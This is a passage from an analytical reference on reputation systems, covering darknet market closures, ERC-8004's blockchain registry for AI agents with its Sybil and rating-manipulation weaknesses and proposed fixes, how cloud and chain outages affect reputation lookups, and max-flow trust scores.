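Even accurate seller ratings don't protect users from a market's operator, because they measure only the sellers' conduct. On average, about two thirds of the users who moved after a closure chose the same new market, usually the largest. This gave its administrators more money to steal and made it a better target for police. After Silk Road closed, the number of sellers on a market called Sheep more than quadrupled within six weeks, and in November 2013 its administrator ran off with users' money. Evolution absorbed much of the trade after Operation Onymous, and its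 administrators ran off with users' money four months later. When AlphaBay closed, many of its users moved to Hansa, which the police were already running.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Police Efforts Help to Erode Trust on Dark Web* summarizes research by the security company Trend Micro, which found widespread concern among users that police were watching the surviving markets or that administrators were planning to steal. A new site, DarkNet Trust, offered to verify sellers, but users then had to trust its operator too.

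### Only good records return

A seller with a bad record has no reason to prove that it is the same seller. Norbutas and colleagues found that the sellers who kept their identities after a closure were mainly successful and highly rated. Waldner and Moeller argue in *Collective Displacement of Regional Cryptomarket Vendors* that popular sellers also have more reason to hurry because they lose more revenue by hesitating, while less popular sellers do better to wait and see what others do.

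Few sellers have much of a reputation to carry over to a new market. Booij and colleagues used keys to reconstruct 2,925 careers on darknet markets between 2011 and 2015. About 80 percent lasted four months on average and produced few sales. Fifty sellers, fewer than 2 percent, earned at least 31 percent of the revenue. Of those 50, 84 percent had sold on more than one market, compared with 31 percent of the least successful group. The top sellers were therefore more likely to have a record on another market when one failed.

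If only good records return after a closure, cheats escape their bad ones. The harm this does depends on how the community treats newcomers. In Friedman and Resnick's model with dues, it does none, because a cheat could change names anyway. Reviving good records spares honest veterans a second round of dues, which keeps the community further from breaking down. On Agora the revival was only partial, since proven veterans still had to lower their prices for three months.

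If a community trusts newcomers and punishes only members with a bad record, sellers who cheated can return as newcomers and be trusted again once a shutdown erases their records. For such a community, backing up complaints elsewhere matters more than helping sellers save their positive reviews.

A seller with a different key on each market can also revive only its good records, much like the players in Pei's model who erase individual reports. A single key would link all the seller's accounts, good and bad. Buyers would be safer if every seller used one key everywhere, but on darknet markets that also makes a seller easier for police to trace, a risk that AI agents in lawful trade don't face.

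## The ERC-8004 registry for AI agents

Darknet sellers lost their ratings because each market kept its own. ERC-8004, a proposed standard for AI agents, puts ratings on public blockchains, which are ledgers that many computers copy and nobody can edit afterward. The ratings can therefore remain available after a marketplace closes. People from MetaMask, the Ethereum Foundation, Google and Coinbase proposed the standard in August 2025, according to Singh (2026). Its contracts (programs that run on a blockchain) went live on Ethereum in January 2026, and copies now run on several other chains. The contracts provide roughly the shared pool of reports that the buyer of a translation needs.

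### What the registries store

The Identity Registry gives each agent a number and records who owns it. The number is a non-fungible token (NFT), a unique digital item that its owner can transfer. In the Reputation Registry, reviewers post numerical ratings with up to two tags that describe what the rating measures. The Validation Registry is meant for independent checks, such as by someone who reruns the same job. Each registry keeps a few facts on the blockchain and the rest in outside files.

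| Registry | On the blockchain | In an outside file |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Agent's number, owner, link to the file | Name, description, addresses of its services |
| Reputation | Reviewer's address, rating, tags, link to the file | Comment, details of the task, proof of payment |
| Validation | Request, validator's address, result from 0 to 100 | Inputs, outputs and evidence |

A reviewer can revoke a rating and anyone can reply to it, but the agent's owner can't remove it. An owner could still bribe a reviewer to revoke a complaint, as in Pei's model of erased records, but here the revocation would stay visible. *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (Liu, 2026) found no revocations among 980 early ratings.

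The outside files are less durable, since many sit on ordinary web servers. The blockchain can store a file's fingerprint, which exposes later changes to the file. Quicknode's *Feedback #1* (2026) shows a rating of 100, tagged "helpful," that an agent on the Base blockchain received in February 2026. The rating's file doesn't match its fingerprint and contains no proof of payment. Its comment praises the ERC-8004 reputation system but doesn't mention any job the agent did.

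### Who may rate an agent

The first draft of the standard, *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025), was stricter about reviewers. It required customers to register, and an agent that accepted a job had to authorize the customer to rate it. On the standard's public discussion thread, also titled *ERC-8004*, one of the designers explained that the agent could not withdraw this permission because it would do so after every bad rating.

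A second draft of Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, from autumn 2025, no longer required customers to register. Customers still needed an agent's permission to rate it, now given as a digital signature, and ratings had to be between 0 and 100. The draft acknowledged that Sybil identities could still inflate an agent's reputation, since a dishonest agent can authorize its own false customers. A later post on the *ERC-8004* thread proposed dropping the permission requirement because it discouraged feedback without preventing such inflation.

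The contracts now in use don't require a seller's permission to rate it, and they set almost no limit on ratings. Removing the permission requirement stopped sellers from blocking critics, but it also let strangers post complaints about sellers they had never hired.

The contracts' only rule about who may review is that an agent's owner and authorized operators can't rate that agent. If the translation seller tries to post a rating of 100 from the wallet that owns its agent, the contract rejects it. But the seller can create a second wallet, send it a few cents for transaction fees, and post the rating from there. The contract accepts this rating because the second wallet's address doesn't match the owner's or any operator's. One extra wallet is enough for any number of ratings because the registry, unlike eBay's score, doesn't count each reviewer only once.

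### Empty registrations and unsupported ratings

For *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every registration and rating on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base from the launch to May 13, 2026. They published their results in June and revised them in October.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
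| Agents with a valid file and a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Agents with at least one rating | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Ratings without evidence of a deal | 98.7% | 100% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybil identities | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings by flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no other ratings | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

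Only about 12,000 of the 173,473 registered agents, or 7 percent, had a valid registration file that listed a service. The count includes every service declared in a file, so some may not respond, although the paper's abstract calls them live. More than half of the agents on Ethereum had no file. Most agents on BNB Smart Chain had one, but more than 49,000 registrations across the three chains, nearly all of them on BNB Smart Chain, used the same description of a trading agent. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) cites a separate study by Mafrur and Khusumanegara that also found many registrations and little activity.

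Xiong and colleagues found no Validation Registry on the main networks, so buyers had only the ratings to rely on. Almost none of the ratings included evidence of a deal, either a proof of payment or a reference to a task. Some reviewers may have had real dealings without documenting them, so the researchers also looked at payments. Agents often pay through x402, a protocol that lets a program pay for a web service in a digital dollar called USDC. Only 6.2 percent of reviewers on Base had ever made the kind of transfer that x402 uses, and they wrote 5.1 percent of the ratings.

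The other ratings could still be genuine, since a customer may pay from one wallet and review from another, and a monitoring service can test whether an agent responds without buying anything. But 11,800 of the rated agents on Base, about two in five, had no registration file when the study ended. A stranger could not have found their services through the registry, so most of their ratings probably didn't come from customers who found them there.

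The numbers also measure different things. Quality on a scale from 0 to 100, response time and revenue all go into the same field, and only the tag shows which is which. SATI's *Agent Reputation Guide* gives an example response time of 560 milliseconds. If an agent has that entry and a quality rating of 100, its average across tags is 330, and that average would rise if the agent became slower. Averaging each tag separately doesn't fully solve the problem, because under the tag "review" on Ethereum, some people rated from 0 to 5 and others from 0 to 100.

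### How many false ratings it takes

The registry's built-in summary is a plain average of whichever ratings the reader selects. Suppose the translation seller has 600 ratings of 95 and a rival wants to bring the average down to 50. After one more rating, the total has to be 601 × 50, or 30,050. The existing ratings add up to 57,000, so the rival submits −26,950. In general, if an agent has n ratings with an average of m, one further rating of

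(n + 1)τ − nm

moves the average to any target τ. The contract accepts values up to 10³⁸ in either direction, so a long record gives no protection. The most-rated agent in the data had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would have reduced its average to zero.

Limiting ratings to between 0 and 100 forces an attacker to submit more false ratings to shift an average. If an agent has n ratings with an average of m, raising the average to τ takes n(τ − m)/(100 − τ) ratings of 100, and lowering it to τ takes n(m − τ)/τ ratings of 0. Xiong and colleagues also suggest using the median, the middle rating when all are in order. The table shows how many false ratings an attacker would need under each method.

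| Attack | Average without limits | Average of ratings from 0 to 100 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower 600 ratings of 95 to a score of 50 or less | 1 | 540 | 600 |
| Raise 10 ratings of 20 to a score of 90 or more | 1 | 70 | 11 |

The median protects a long good record better than the average does, especially against small changes. With 34 zeros, the seller's limited average falls below 90, while the median stays at 95 until there are as many false ratings as honest ones. But the median gives less protection against a cheat with a short record. If the cheat has ten honest ratings, eleven false ones are enough to determine the median, and the honest ratings then have no effect on the score, though they would still lower an average.

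The median also hides fraud against a minority of customers. If a seller cheats 40 of every 100 customers, and those 40 rate it 0 while the rest rate it 100, its average rating is 60 but its median is 100.

Neither method makes manipulation expensive. On Base, the median fee for posting a rating was $0.0027, so even 600 false ratings would cost $1.62. Most agents have far fewer honest ratings to overcome: rated agents on Base had 4.3 ratings on average, and five false ratings can outvote four honest ones for about 1.4 cents. Xiong and colleagues calculated how many ratings of 100 would lift an agent's average to 90, a level a buyer might treat as trustworthy. The median was one rating on all three chains, costing $0.0027 on Base, $0.0042 on BNB Smart Chain and $0.055 on Ethereum. The eBay sellers who traded one-cent items for feedback lost 29 cents per rating, about a hundred times the cost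 on Base.

Xiong and colleagues compare the $0.0027 cost of the manipulation with the total payments that agents on Base had received. The median total was $0.70, or 259 times that cost, and the mean was $16.74. The median covers only agents with at least one payment that the researchers could assign to them, and it leaves out payments through escrow. What an agent had received may also differ greatly from what a cheat could gain with a better score. Because the typical sums are so small, theft may not be the main reason for the false ratings so far. The researchers didn't examine whether manipulated scores had cost anyone money.

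### Reviewers with a common source of money

A new wallet normally can't pay transaction fees until someone sends it some of the blockchain's own currency. Xiong and colleagues identified who first funded each reviewer, then who first funded that sender. If wallet A first funded B, and B first funded C, then B and C belong to the same group. They also linked groups on different blockchains when the same address appeared in both. They treated reviewers in a shared group as Sybil identities, which gave the shares of 73.5, 59.2 and 90.6 percent in the table.

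They then removed all ratings by flagged reviewers. On Ethereum, 15.8 percent of rated agents had no ratings left, compared with 77.9 percent on BNB Smart Chain and 86.8 percent on Base. (A table in the body of the paper gives 15.5, 72.3 and 89.4 percent, but the abstract and the detailed breakdown agree on the figures used here.)

Reviewers can share a source of money for innocent reasons, such as an employer funding its employees' wallets. Cryptocurrency exchanges are a bigger concern, because they typically pay withdrawals to thousands of unrelated customers from a few ordinary wallets. Xiong and colleagues excluded funders that were contracts, but they describe no exclusion for exchanges. The second draft of the standard also encouraged applications to pay reviewers' fees, which an application might do by funding their wallets.

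The study has no comparison group, so it is unclear how serious this problem is. If the same method also linked most ordinary wallets on Base that had never rated an agent, the 90.6 percent figure for reviewers would mean little.

The reviewers' behavior is better evidence, and it is strongest for BNB Smart Chain. About 45 flagged reviewers there wrote some 28,000 ratings, or around 630 each. One wallet had funded 20 of them, and those 20 posted 6,295 ratings in their busiest 24 hours. Ordinary customers don't post ratings at this rate, even if they share a funder. A custodian that signs transactions for many companies, as one participant describes on the *ERC-8004* thread, could look like one very busy reviewer, but it would have no obvious reason to use 20 wallets.

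On Base, the researchers traced 80 reviewers to one operator. Each gave ratings of 100 to ten agents, and 79 of the 80 wallets never made another transaction. The operator had funded them through a contract, so the basic method, which ignores contracts, would have missed this group. An attacker who knows the basic method can avoid it by funding wallets through a contract.

The case is weakest for Ethereum. Flagged reviewers there wrote fewer than three ratings each on average, while the others wrote about eleven. An attacker's throwaway wallets would show this pattern, but so would ordinary customers who had bought their currency from the same exchange. However, among Ethereum agents that offered a service and had ratings from both flagged and other reviewers, the flagged reviewers' ratings raised the median agent's score by 15.9 points, as one would expect if sellers were buying or inventing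 praise.

Flagged ratings lowered the median agent's score by about nine points on BNB Smart Chain and hardly changed it on Base. Xiong and colleagues describe much of this activity as automated seeding of ratings across many agents. Such seeding makes the registry less informative even if nobody intended to promote a particular seller.

Some flagged ratings on Base refer to real payments. Of the 770 ratings there with a proof of payment, 669 include a code that identifies a specific x402 transfer, and 668 of those transfers went to one escrow service. At least 611 of the 668 ratings came from flagged reviewers. These reviewers may have been genuine customers whose wallets received money from the same service, sellers paying themselves, or people who copied the code from someone else's payment. The registry doesn't check that the reviewer made the payment or that the rated agent received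 it.

The flagged shares are therefore best read as the proportion of reviewers with a traceable financial link to another reviewer. The true share of Sybil identities could be lower, or higher if many attackers used contracts. *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?* provides some evidence that the ratings aren't pure noise, since agents with more blockchain activity tended to have higher adjusted reputations. It also found that most ratings came from ordinary wallets, with little sign of agents systematically rating one another.

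### Identities that can change hands

The first draft of ERC-8004 did not make identities tradable tokens and mentioned NFTs only as a possible future direction. The second draft made identities transferable and listed agent marketplaces among the standard's uses. When an owner transfers an agent's token, all the agent's ratings go with it, which makes pseudonym laundering possible. On the *ERC-8004* thread, a software developer objected that someone who buys a successful trading agent's token doesn't acquire the performance that earned the agent its score.

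Nobody appears to have documented an agent that had good ratings before a sale and complaints after it. Xiong and colleagues tracked transfers for the 50 addresses that received the most new registrations on each chain, and the transfers they describe look like ordinary distribution. For example, an account associated with a platform called Nookplot received 6,975 new identities and transferred 6,909 of them to separate addresses. Liu's dataset also records changes of ownership. Neither study reports a search for such agents, although the public data would allow one.

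Low prices for false ratings may discourage swindlers from buying the names of established agents. A swindler has little use for someone else's good record if a forged one costs less than a cent. If a reform made ratings hard to forge, buying names would become more attractive because a newcomer couldn't easily produce a good record. Stronger defenses against Sybil identities could therefore increase pseudonym laundering.

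A transfer on the blockchain is public, unlike the secret sales in Tadelis's models, so buyers could ignore all ratings from before the last change of owner. This would do little harm to platforms that hand out new identities, because those identities have no ratings to lose, but an honest company that moved its agent to a more secure wallet would lose the agent's ratings. Old ratings would also still count if an owner shared the key or changed the agent's software. RNWY's *ERC-8004* promotes the company's own non-transferable identities as an alternative, but an owner could still share the key to one.

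Ratings move with an agent's token but not from one blockchain to another. *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)* explains that a contract on Base can't verify that an agent there is the same as one on BNB Smart Chain. The only link between the two is a list in the registration file, which the agent's operator writes. An agent can therefore leave a bad record behind by registering on another chain and leaving its old number off the list. Good records on one chain also don't help much on another. Xiong and colleagues found 159 agents with ratings on both BNB Smart Chain and Base, and their scores on the two were unrelated. Nearly all scored 90 to 100 on BNB Smart Chain, but their scores on Base ranged from 40 to 100. The researchers advise making ratings on each chain more reliable before combining them, because otherwise false ratings from the weakest chain would spread to the others.

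### Filtering outside the registry

The registry's designers say its purpose is to make ratings public in a common format. They never presented the plain average of all ratings as a measure of trust, and they expected other organizations to assess the reviewers and calculate better scores. The second draft warned that results would be open to Sybil attacks unless readers selected which reviewers to count, and the current summary function requires readers to provide a list of reviewers.

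This is a fair reply to the arithmetic above, because a reader who counts only trusted reviewers can ignore a rating of −26,950 from a stranger. But somebody has to compile the list of trusted reviewers, and Xiong and colleagues found that the systems for assessing reviewers did not yet exist. Outside filters also have little information to use as long as almost no rating includes evidence of a deal.

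Quicknode (2026) runs a website for browsing the registry, with a simple filter that counts only unrevoked ratings between 0 and 100 under approved tags. This excludes extreme values and response times, but a rating of 100 that a seller gives itself from a second wallet can still count. Other services calculate their own scores, so even though the ratings are decentralized, a buyer has to trust the company that runs the service.

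Xiong and colleagues recommend that the standard itself include a common test for whether an agent is active, fixed units and ranges for each tag, and a default score based on a median or an average that excludes extreme ratings. They would also limit each reviewer's influence on a score, since one reviewer on Base had rated the same agent 1,181 times. Ratings would have to refer to a real payment or task, or at least carry a label showing whether they do. Reviewers might also put up a deposit that they would lose if a rating proved false, so that changing a score would cost more when more money depended on it.

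Their last proposal limits the combined influence of reviewers who share a source of money and extends the ban on self-rating to wallets that the agent's owner has funded. This would stop the translation seller from using its second wallet to rate itself. It could also penalize honest users, as EigenTrust did when it gave low scores to honest students in the Maze network because they dealt mostly with one another. If each funding group got one vote, 500 genuine customers who bought their currency from the same exchange would have one vote between them, while an attacker who funded ten wallets from ten different exchanges would have ten.

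Requiring proof of payment wouldn't stop a seller from buying from itself. Deposits need an arbiter and discourage honest reviewers, who would have to risk money to post a rating that gains them nothing. Xiong and colleagues have not tested any of these changes, and in their October revision they still describe them as proposals for a future version of the standard.

Some developers have built partial fixes on top of the existing contracts. On the *ERC-8004* thread, Assay Protocol's developers describe an escrow contract on Base that posts a rating after each successful payment. AgentBond's developers describe a test version of their project in which an agent deposits money before a job and forfeits it to the customer if two of three reviewers decide that the agent failed. Ethereum has also published a companion proposal for verification providers, which would check, among other things, the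 security of any contract listed in an agent's registration file. These additions don't stop anyone from posting unsupported ratings to the same registry. A buyer benefits from them only if its software can identify the ratings that came from the escrow contract and ignores the rest.

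## Cloud outages beneath decentralized registries

A single failure is unlikely to destroy ERC-8004's ratings, but buyers usually read them through ordinary companies that serve thousands of other agents. When one of these companies has an outage, buyers may be unable to read the ratings.

### What one lookup depends on

Suppose the publisher's agent wants to read the translation seller's ratings on Base. The table lists the services it needs and who shares them.

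| Service | What the buyer needs it for | Who shares it |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud host | Running the buyer's own agent | Many agents in the same data centers |
| Domain name system (DNS) | Turning the name of a server into a network address | Almost everyone |
| Access provider | Reading the blockchain | All of the provider's customers |
| Blockchain | Supplying up-to-date ratings | Every agent registered there |
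| Index of past events | Finding the files attached to ratings | All users of the index |
| File server | Supplying comments and proofs of payment | Sometimes a single reviewer or platform |
| Seller's server | Describing the service and doing the work | Sometimes the seller alone |

An access provider runs nodes, the computers that hold copies of a blockchain, and uses them to answer other people's queries. A buyer could run its own node, but even researchers often rent access. *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* relied on one provider, Alchemy, for all its blockchain data.

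The index is needed because the registry saves space by not storing the address of a rating's attached file. Xiong and colleagues explain that the contract instead writes the address only once, in the blockchain's event log, so a buyer that wants the file has to search the log or pay someone who has indexed it.

Ethereum's first draft of the standard stored each rating in a file that the customer hosted, and mentioned incentives to keep these files available only as a possible future direction. Ratings are now stored on the blockchain, so they remain available when a file server fails, but the supporting evidence does not. That could still hurt honest sellers. If a buyer counts only ratings with proof of payment and can't open the files, the buyer can't tell a seller with 600 documented sales from one with 600 invented sales.

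Sellers' registration files vary in how well they would survive an outage. On BNB Smart Chain, 81 percent of agents store the file on the blockchain itself, according to Xiong and colleagues. On Base, about 29 percent do, and another 27 percent use ordinary web servers. Many files are unavailable even on a normal day. Of 2,144 early agents on Ethereum that listed a file, only 72 returned valid data. The others failed mostly because the address led to an ordinary web page, an error or nothing.

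### The AWS outage of October 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out computers and databases. Its *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains how a fault in the Northern Virginia region spread for about fourteen and a half hours on October 19 and 20, 2025.

One program regularly drew up plans listing the network addresses behind each service. Three independent copies of another program applied the plans, so that one could fail without harm. That night one copy was unusually slow. While it worked through an old plan, another copy applied a newer one and began deleting outdated plans. The slow copy had checked only at the start that its plan was the latest, so it overwrote the new plan with the old one. The cleanup then deleted that old plan, which left DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services rely on, with no address in DNS.

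AWS restored the address in less than three hours, but the systems that start new servers had fallen too far behind to recover on their own. Servers that were already running stayed up, so an agent on one of them could have continued to work, while an agent that needed a new server for each job might have failed to start until the following afternoon. Customers with copies of their databases in other regions could read those copies, although they lagged behind the originals.

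AWS's support website moved to another region as planned but still locked out legitimate customers. The site was designed to skip a check of account information if the check didn't respond, but the check responded with invalid data. Any program that checks reputations, such as a buyer's software, can fail in the same way if it handles missing answers but not wrong ones.

Access to blockchains failed within half an hour. Infura's *Polygon Mainnet JSON-RPC API* incident report (2025) records an outage from 07:16 UTC on October 20 that affected access to seven networks, including Ethereum and Base. Infura announced a fix at 10:22, reported at 15:40 that the problem had returned, and announced another fix at 22:26. It offered to forward requests to partner companies, but only for customers on certain plans who had turned that option on. Moralis, a competitor, reported an outage 23 minutes after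 Infura's first notice. According to Moralis' *API Service Disruption (AWS Outage)*, its data was not fully up to date again until 20:47.

Base itself lost capacity for an hour and 27 minutes that morning and blamed AWS, according to Pingoru's copy of its status notices, *Limited network capacity* (2025). Pingoru's *High RPC latency and transaction inclusion times on Base Mainnet* (2025) reports another two hours of slow reads and delayed transactions that evening.

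None of these operators measured the outage's effect on reputation, and ERC-8004's contracts did not go live on Ethereum until three months later, so how buyers would have acted without the ratings is a theoretical question. The outage does show that a failure at one cloud company can cut off access to several blockchains at once.

### The halts on Base in June 2026

By June 2026 the registry was in use, mostly on Base. Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *The Web4 Agent Economy* that Base held 79 percent of all ERC-8004 ratings in early August. Their source probably leaves out some agents, since it lists fewer on Base than Xiong and colleagues had counted in May, but Base had the same share of the ratings across three chains in the May data.

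Base copies its transactions to Ethereum but relies on a single sequencer, the service that orders transactions and produces blocks. Pingoru's *Base Mainnet Chain Stall* (2026) reproduces the notices from June 25, when the sequencer accepted an invalid block and could not build on it. Base reported the problem at 16:03 UTC and had resumed producing blocks by 17:51. The next day, production stopped again for about 15 minutes. The Defiant noted that nothing on Ethereum was lost, but The Block's *Base suffers second mainnet stall in two days* (2026) reports that the longer halt interrupted withdrawals.

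While a chain is halted, nobody can post a rating or make a payment on it. At the rate Jin and colleagues measured that summer, a two-hour halt on Base would delay about 32,000 x402 payments, worth some $1,800 in total. Old ratings should remain readable, because nodes still hold the chain up to its last block.

Buyers faced a greater risk after the halt, when nodes run by other companies stayed stuck at the last block before it until somebody restarted them. A stuck node can still answer queries, but its answers leave out every complaint posted since that block. Indexes can also fall behind. Dune's *Previous incidents* (2026) shows that its copy of Base's data was out of date on June 25 until 20:24 UTC, two and a half hours after blocks resumed. A week later, its copies of Ethereum's blocks and event logs also went out of date.

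Again, no operator reported what happened to reputation lookups, and nobody appears to have studied it.

### How many lookups have to succeed

The following calculation is original to this reference. It again uses the donation game, in which a donor gives up c so that a recipient gains b, and each then takes the other role with a new partner. Each lookup now succeeds with probability q, independently of the others. For now, names are fixed, every act of cheating reaches the records, and a bad mark is permanent.

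Under the fail-open rule, a donor helps unless it reads a bad record. An agent that has cheated once can't clear its name, so it may as well cheat every time. On each turn as donor it saves c. On its next turn as recipient it still gets b if the donor can't read its record, and loses b if the donor can. The expected loss is γqb, so the rule deters cheating if

γqb ≥ c.

Under the fail-closed rule, a donor helps only if it reads a good record. A cheat never receives anything again. An honest donor that has read a good record pays c now, and each of its later exchanges takes place with probability q:

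−c + q(γb − γ²c + γ³b − …) = −c + qγ(b − γc) / (1 − γ²)

This is at least zero if

q ≥ c(1 − γ²) / [γ(b − γc)].

With b = 3, c = 1 and γ = 0.9, fail-open needs 37 percent of lookups to succeed and fail-closed needs only 10 percent. But fail-closed gives up every exchange in which the lookup fails.

| Lookups that succeed | Exchanges under fail-open | Exchanges under fail-closed |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 100% |
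| 80% | 100% | 80% |
| 50% | 100% | 50% |
| 20% | None (cheating pays) | 20% |
| 5% | None (cheating pays) | None (cheating pays) |

Fail-open is therefore better whenever it deters cheating. When it doesn't, donors could help only some of the recipients they can't check. At q = 0.2, helping 29 percent of them would still deter cheating and raise the share of completed exchanges from 20 to 43 percent. A public random number would have to decide whom to help, because otherwise a donor could always claim that it had drawn a refusal.

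Plain fail-closed has a similar weakness. The calculation assumes that nobody blames a donor for refusing after a failed lookup. A selfish donor could therefore read a good record, refuse anyway and claim that its access provider was down. Others can verify that the whole chain halted, but not that one donor had a private connection error. Under fail-open, a donor has no such excuse, because only a bad record justifies a refusal and anyone can check the record later.

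Lending services on Base failed closed during an earlier halt, which lasted 33 minutes on August 5, 2025, according to Pingoru (2025). A monitoring service stopped supplying prices when it detected the halt, and lending froze. Blockworks' *Base outage highlights growing pains of a chain with real users* (2025) reports that this prevented lenders from seizing collateral at wrong prices, and that no loans went bad. The half-hour freeze was worthwhile there, but it might not be for the publisher that needs its contract by the evening.

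### When names are free

Now suppose agents can take a new name whenever they like but use only one at a time. If donors help every name with an empty record, neither rule deters anyone, as in Friedman and Resnick's model.

Donors can instead refuse any name that has never helped anyone, according to the records they can read. A new name then gives no advantage over one with a bad reputation, and both thresholds do not change. However, honest newcomers who need help before they have had a chance to give it will be refused.

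Under fail-open, the community can soften this by refusing newcomers only with probability d. Since donors can refuse only the newcomers they recognize, the condition becomes γqdb ≥ c. With perfect lookups, d = 0.37 is enough. If half of lookups fail, d has to rise to 0.74, and at q = 0.37 donors have to refuse every newcomer they recognize. Unreliable lookups therefore make things harder for honest newcomers even before cooperation breaks down.

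Real populations also contain agents that cheat whatever the incentives, and an outage can expose buyers to more of them. Suppose the translation is worth 60 dollars to the publisher and costs 40. The publisher gains 20 dollars if the seller is honest and loses 40 if the seller cheats, so fail-open makes sense only if at least two thirds of the sellers it can't check are honest. That may well be true on an ordinary day, but during an outage one cheat can make offers under a thousand new names that buyers would normally ignore, so the publisher shouldn't rely on the usual share of honest sellers.

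### Cheating during a known outage

Averages make outages look harmless. If a lookup needs five services that each work 99 percent of the time and fail independently, about 95 percent of lookups succeed. An outage that stops all lookups for 14.5 hours lasts only 0.17 percent of a year. Both figures leave q far above the thresholds.

But those thresholds assume that a donor can't tell whether the next lookup will fail. When a whole service is down, everyone can see it. Suppose, again as this reference's own calculation, that all lookups will fail for a known number of rounds and then work perfectly, and that other agents keep following the fail-open rule. With fixed names, a cheat enjoys free help until the outage ends and then gets nothing ever again. If the outage covers its next m turns as recipient, cheating pays only when

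γ²ᵐ < c / (γb).

At γ = 0.9, the outage has to cover five such turns, or about ten rounds. For an agent that values the future more, with γ = 0.999, it would have to cover about 1,100 rounds.

When agents can change names freely, a one-round outage is enough for a cheat to benefit. The cheat takes a new name, receives b from a donor that can't tell it from a veteran, and then helps someone on its next turn. When the outage ends, its record shows one good deed. The cheat's patience makes no difference, because it gives up no later benefits. An honest community with fixed names could ignore such a short outage.

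Delayed reports do the same damage as failed lookups. If complaints reach the records only after a cheat has had m more turns as recipient, the condition for fixed names is unchanged. With free names, a cheat can keep using its good name until the complaints appear and then drop it. Victims' software also has to save complaints and resend them once the chain recovers, or they will never be recorded.

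An outage helps a cheat most if it blocks lookups but not payments. A halt on Base stops both new complaints and Base payments, so sellers can't collect advance payments there while it lasts. The loss of an access provider is more dangerous because a buyer may be unable to read a seller's ratings but still able to pay. In an x402 payment, the buyer only signs an authorization, and a company called a facilitator submits it to the blockchain. Jin and colleagues counted 21 known facilitators on Base.

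### Backups that fail together

Using several access providers would help if their failures were unrelated. If three providers are each down 5 percent of the time, independently of one another, all three are down for about one in 8,000 lookups. If all three rent their servers from the same cloud region, they could be down together nearly 5 percent of the time. Infura and Moralis are separate companies, but a buyer that used Infura with Moralis as a backup would have lost both on the morning of October 20, 2025.

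Using separate clouds doesn't help when the blockchain itself stops. Pingoru's *Base Mainnet Network Wide Stall* (2026) shows that Alchemy's service for Base stalled for 16 minutes on June 26, 2026, because Base itself had stalled. Buyers can't check a seller's Base ratings on another chain during such a stall, because the ratings don't appear there.

A saved copy of the ratings protects against both kinds of failure. Even at a kilobyte each, the 527,270 ratings that Jin and colleagues counted across all networks would fit into about half a gigabyte, so an ordinary agent could keep them all. During an outage, a copy made six hours earlier still shows the veteran's 600 reports but not a name that a cheat created an hour ago. The buyer can then refuse unknown names and keep dealing with established ones, which neither fail-open nor fail-closed allows. The only honest sellers shut out by mistake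 are those who registered within those six hours.

The buyer has to know how old its copy is. Each block records when it was created, so software can compare the latest block it has with the clock and reject anything too old. Without this check, the buyer can't tell a stuck node from a working one. Jin and colleagues collected software faults, including one in a trading tool that returned old market data and gave no reliable view of the current state.

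The older a copy is, the more a cheat can also steal before buyers notice. A seller that takes ten advance payments an hour, each of 40 dollars, could collect 2,400 dollars from buyers whose copies are six hours old. If everyone updates at midnight, the best time to start cheating is just afterward, so buyers are safer if they update at irregular times. A copy offers no protection against a swindler who buys an established name after the copy was made, because it still shows the previous owner's good record and no change of ownership.

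## Scores built from one's own dealings, from Tribler to payments between AI agents

Strangers can't forge a buyer's own records of past trades, and the buyer can still read them when a registry fails. But those records cover only the sellers it has dealt with. A max-flow score extends them to other sellers by following chains of recorded dealings outward from the buyer. The score is the most trust the buyer can route to a seller along those chains when each link has a limited capacity.

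### Ten Sybil identities and two links

Suppose Ida's agent has received 8 units of work from Jon's agent and 5 from Kim's, so she trusts Jon up to 8 and Kim up to 5. Jon reports receiving 4 units from Lea and 2 from Mal. Kim reports receiving 6 from Lea, 4 from Nia and 1 from Mal. Ida has never dealt with Lea, Nia or Mal.

To score Lea, Ida routes as much trust to her as the links allow. The chain through Jon carries 4, because Jon has received only 4 from Lea. The chain through Kim carries 5, because Ida trusts Kim only up to 5. Lea's score is the sum, 9. By the same method, Nia scores 4 and Mal scores 3.

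Mal now registers ten Sybil identities. He reports that each has done 1,000 units of work for him, and they report the same about him. His score stays at 3 because all trust that reaches his group must pass through Jon's link to him, which carries 2, or Kim's, which carries 1. A max-flow score cannot exceed the combined capacity of any set of links that separates the evaluator from the target, so links within Mal's group add nothing. Because every evaluator starts from its own dealings, the theorem against symmetric scores does not apply, and nobody has to choose pre-trusted peers.

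However, each of the ten Sybil identities also scores 3, because Ida calculates each score separately and each calculation can reuse the same two links. If she does as much work for each identity as its score allows, she will do 30 units in total, although Mal did only 3 units of honest work.

The example counts only what recipients report. If Ida also counted suppliers' reports, Mal could claim to have done 1,000 units of work for Jon and 1,000 for Kim, and his score would rise to 13, the total of her trust in them.

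### Simulated file sharing with free identities

*Robust Incentive Techniques for Peer-to-Peer Networks* (Feldman, Lai and colleagues, 2004) tested max-flow scores in a simulated file-sharing network, usually with 100 peers. In each round, every peer makes one request and receives one. A peer loses 1 point when it serves a request and gains 7 when its own request is served, so the average peer gains 6 points per round if everyone cooperates. At the start, a third of the peers always serve, a third never do, and a third reciprocate, which means they favor peers that have provided a lot compared with what they have consumed. Peers gradually switch to strategies that seem to gain more points.

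When reciprocating peers knew only their own dealings, average earnings reached 3.7 in a network of 60 peers but only 0.5 in a network of 120, where peers rarely met the same partner again. Private records worked in larger networks if peers sought out past partners and those partners stayed. Sharing records among all peers removed the limit on size, and cooperation survived even when about 10 percent of the peers left each round.

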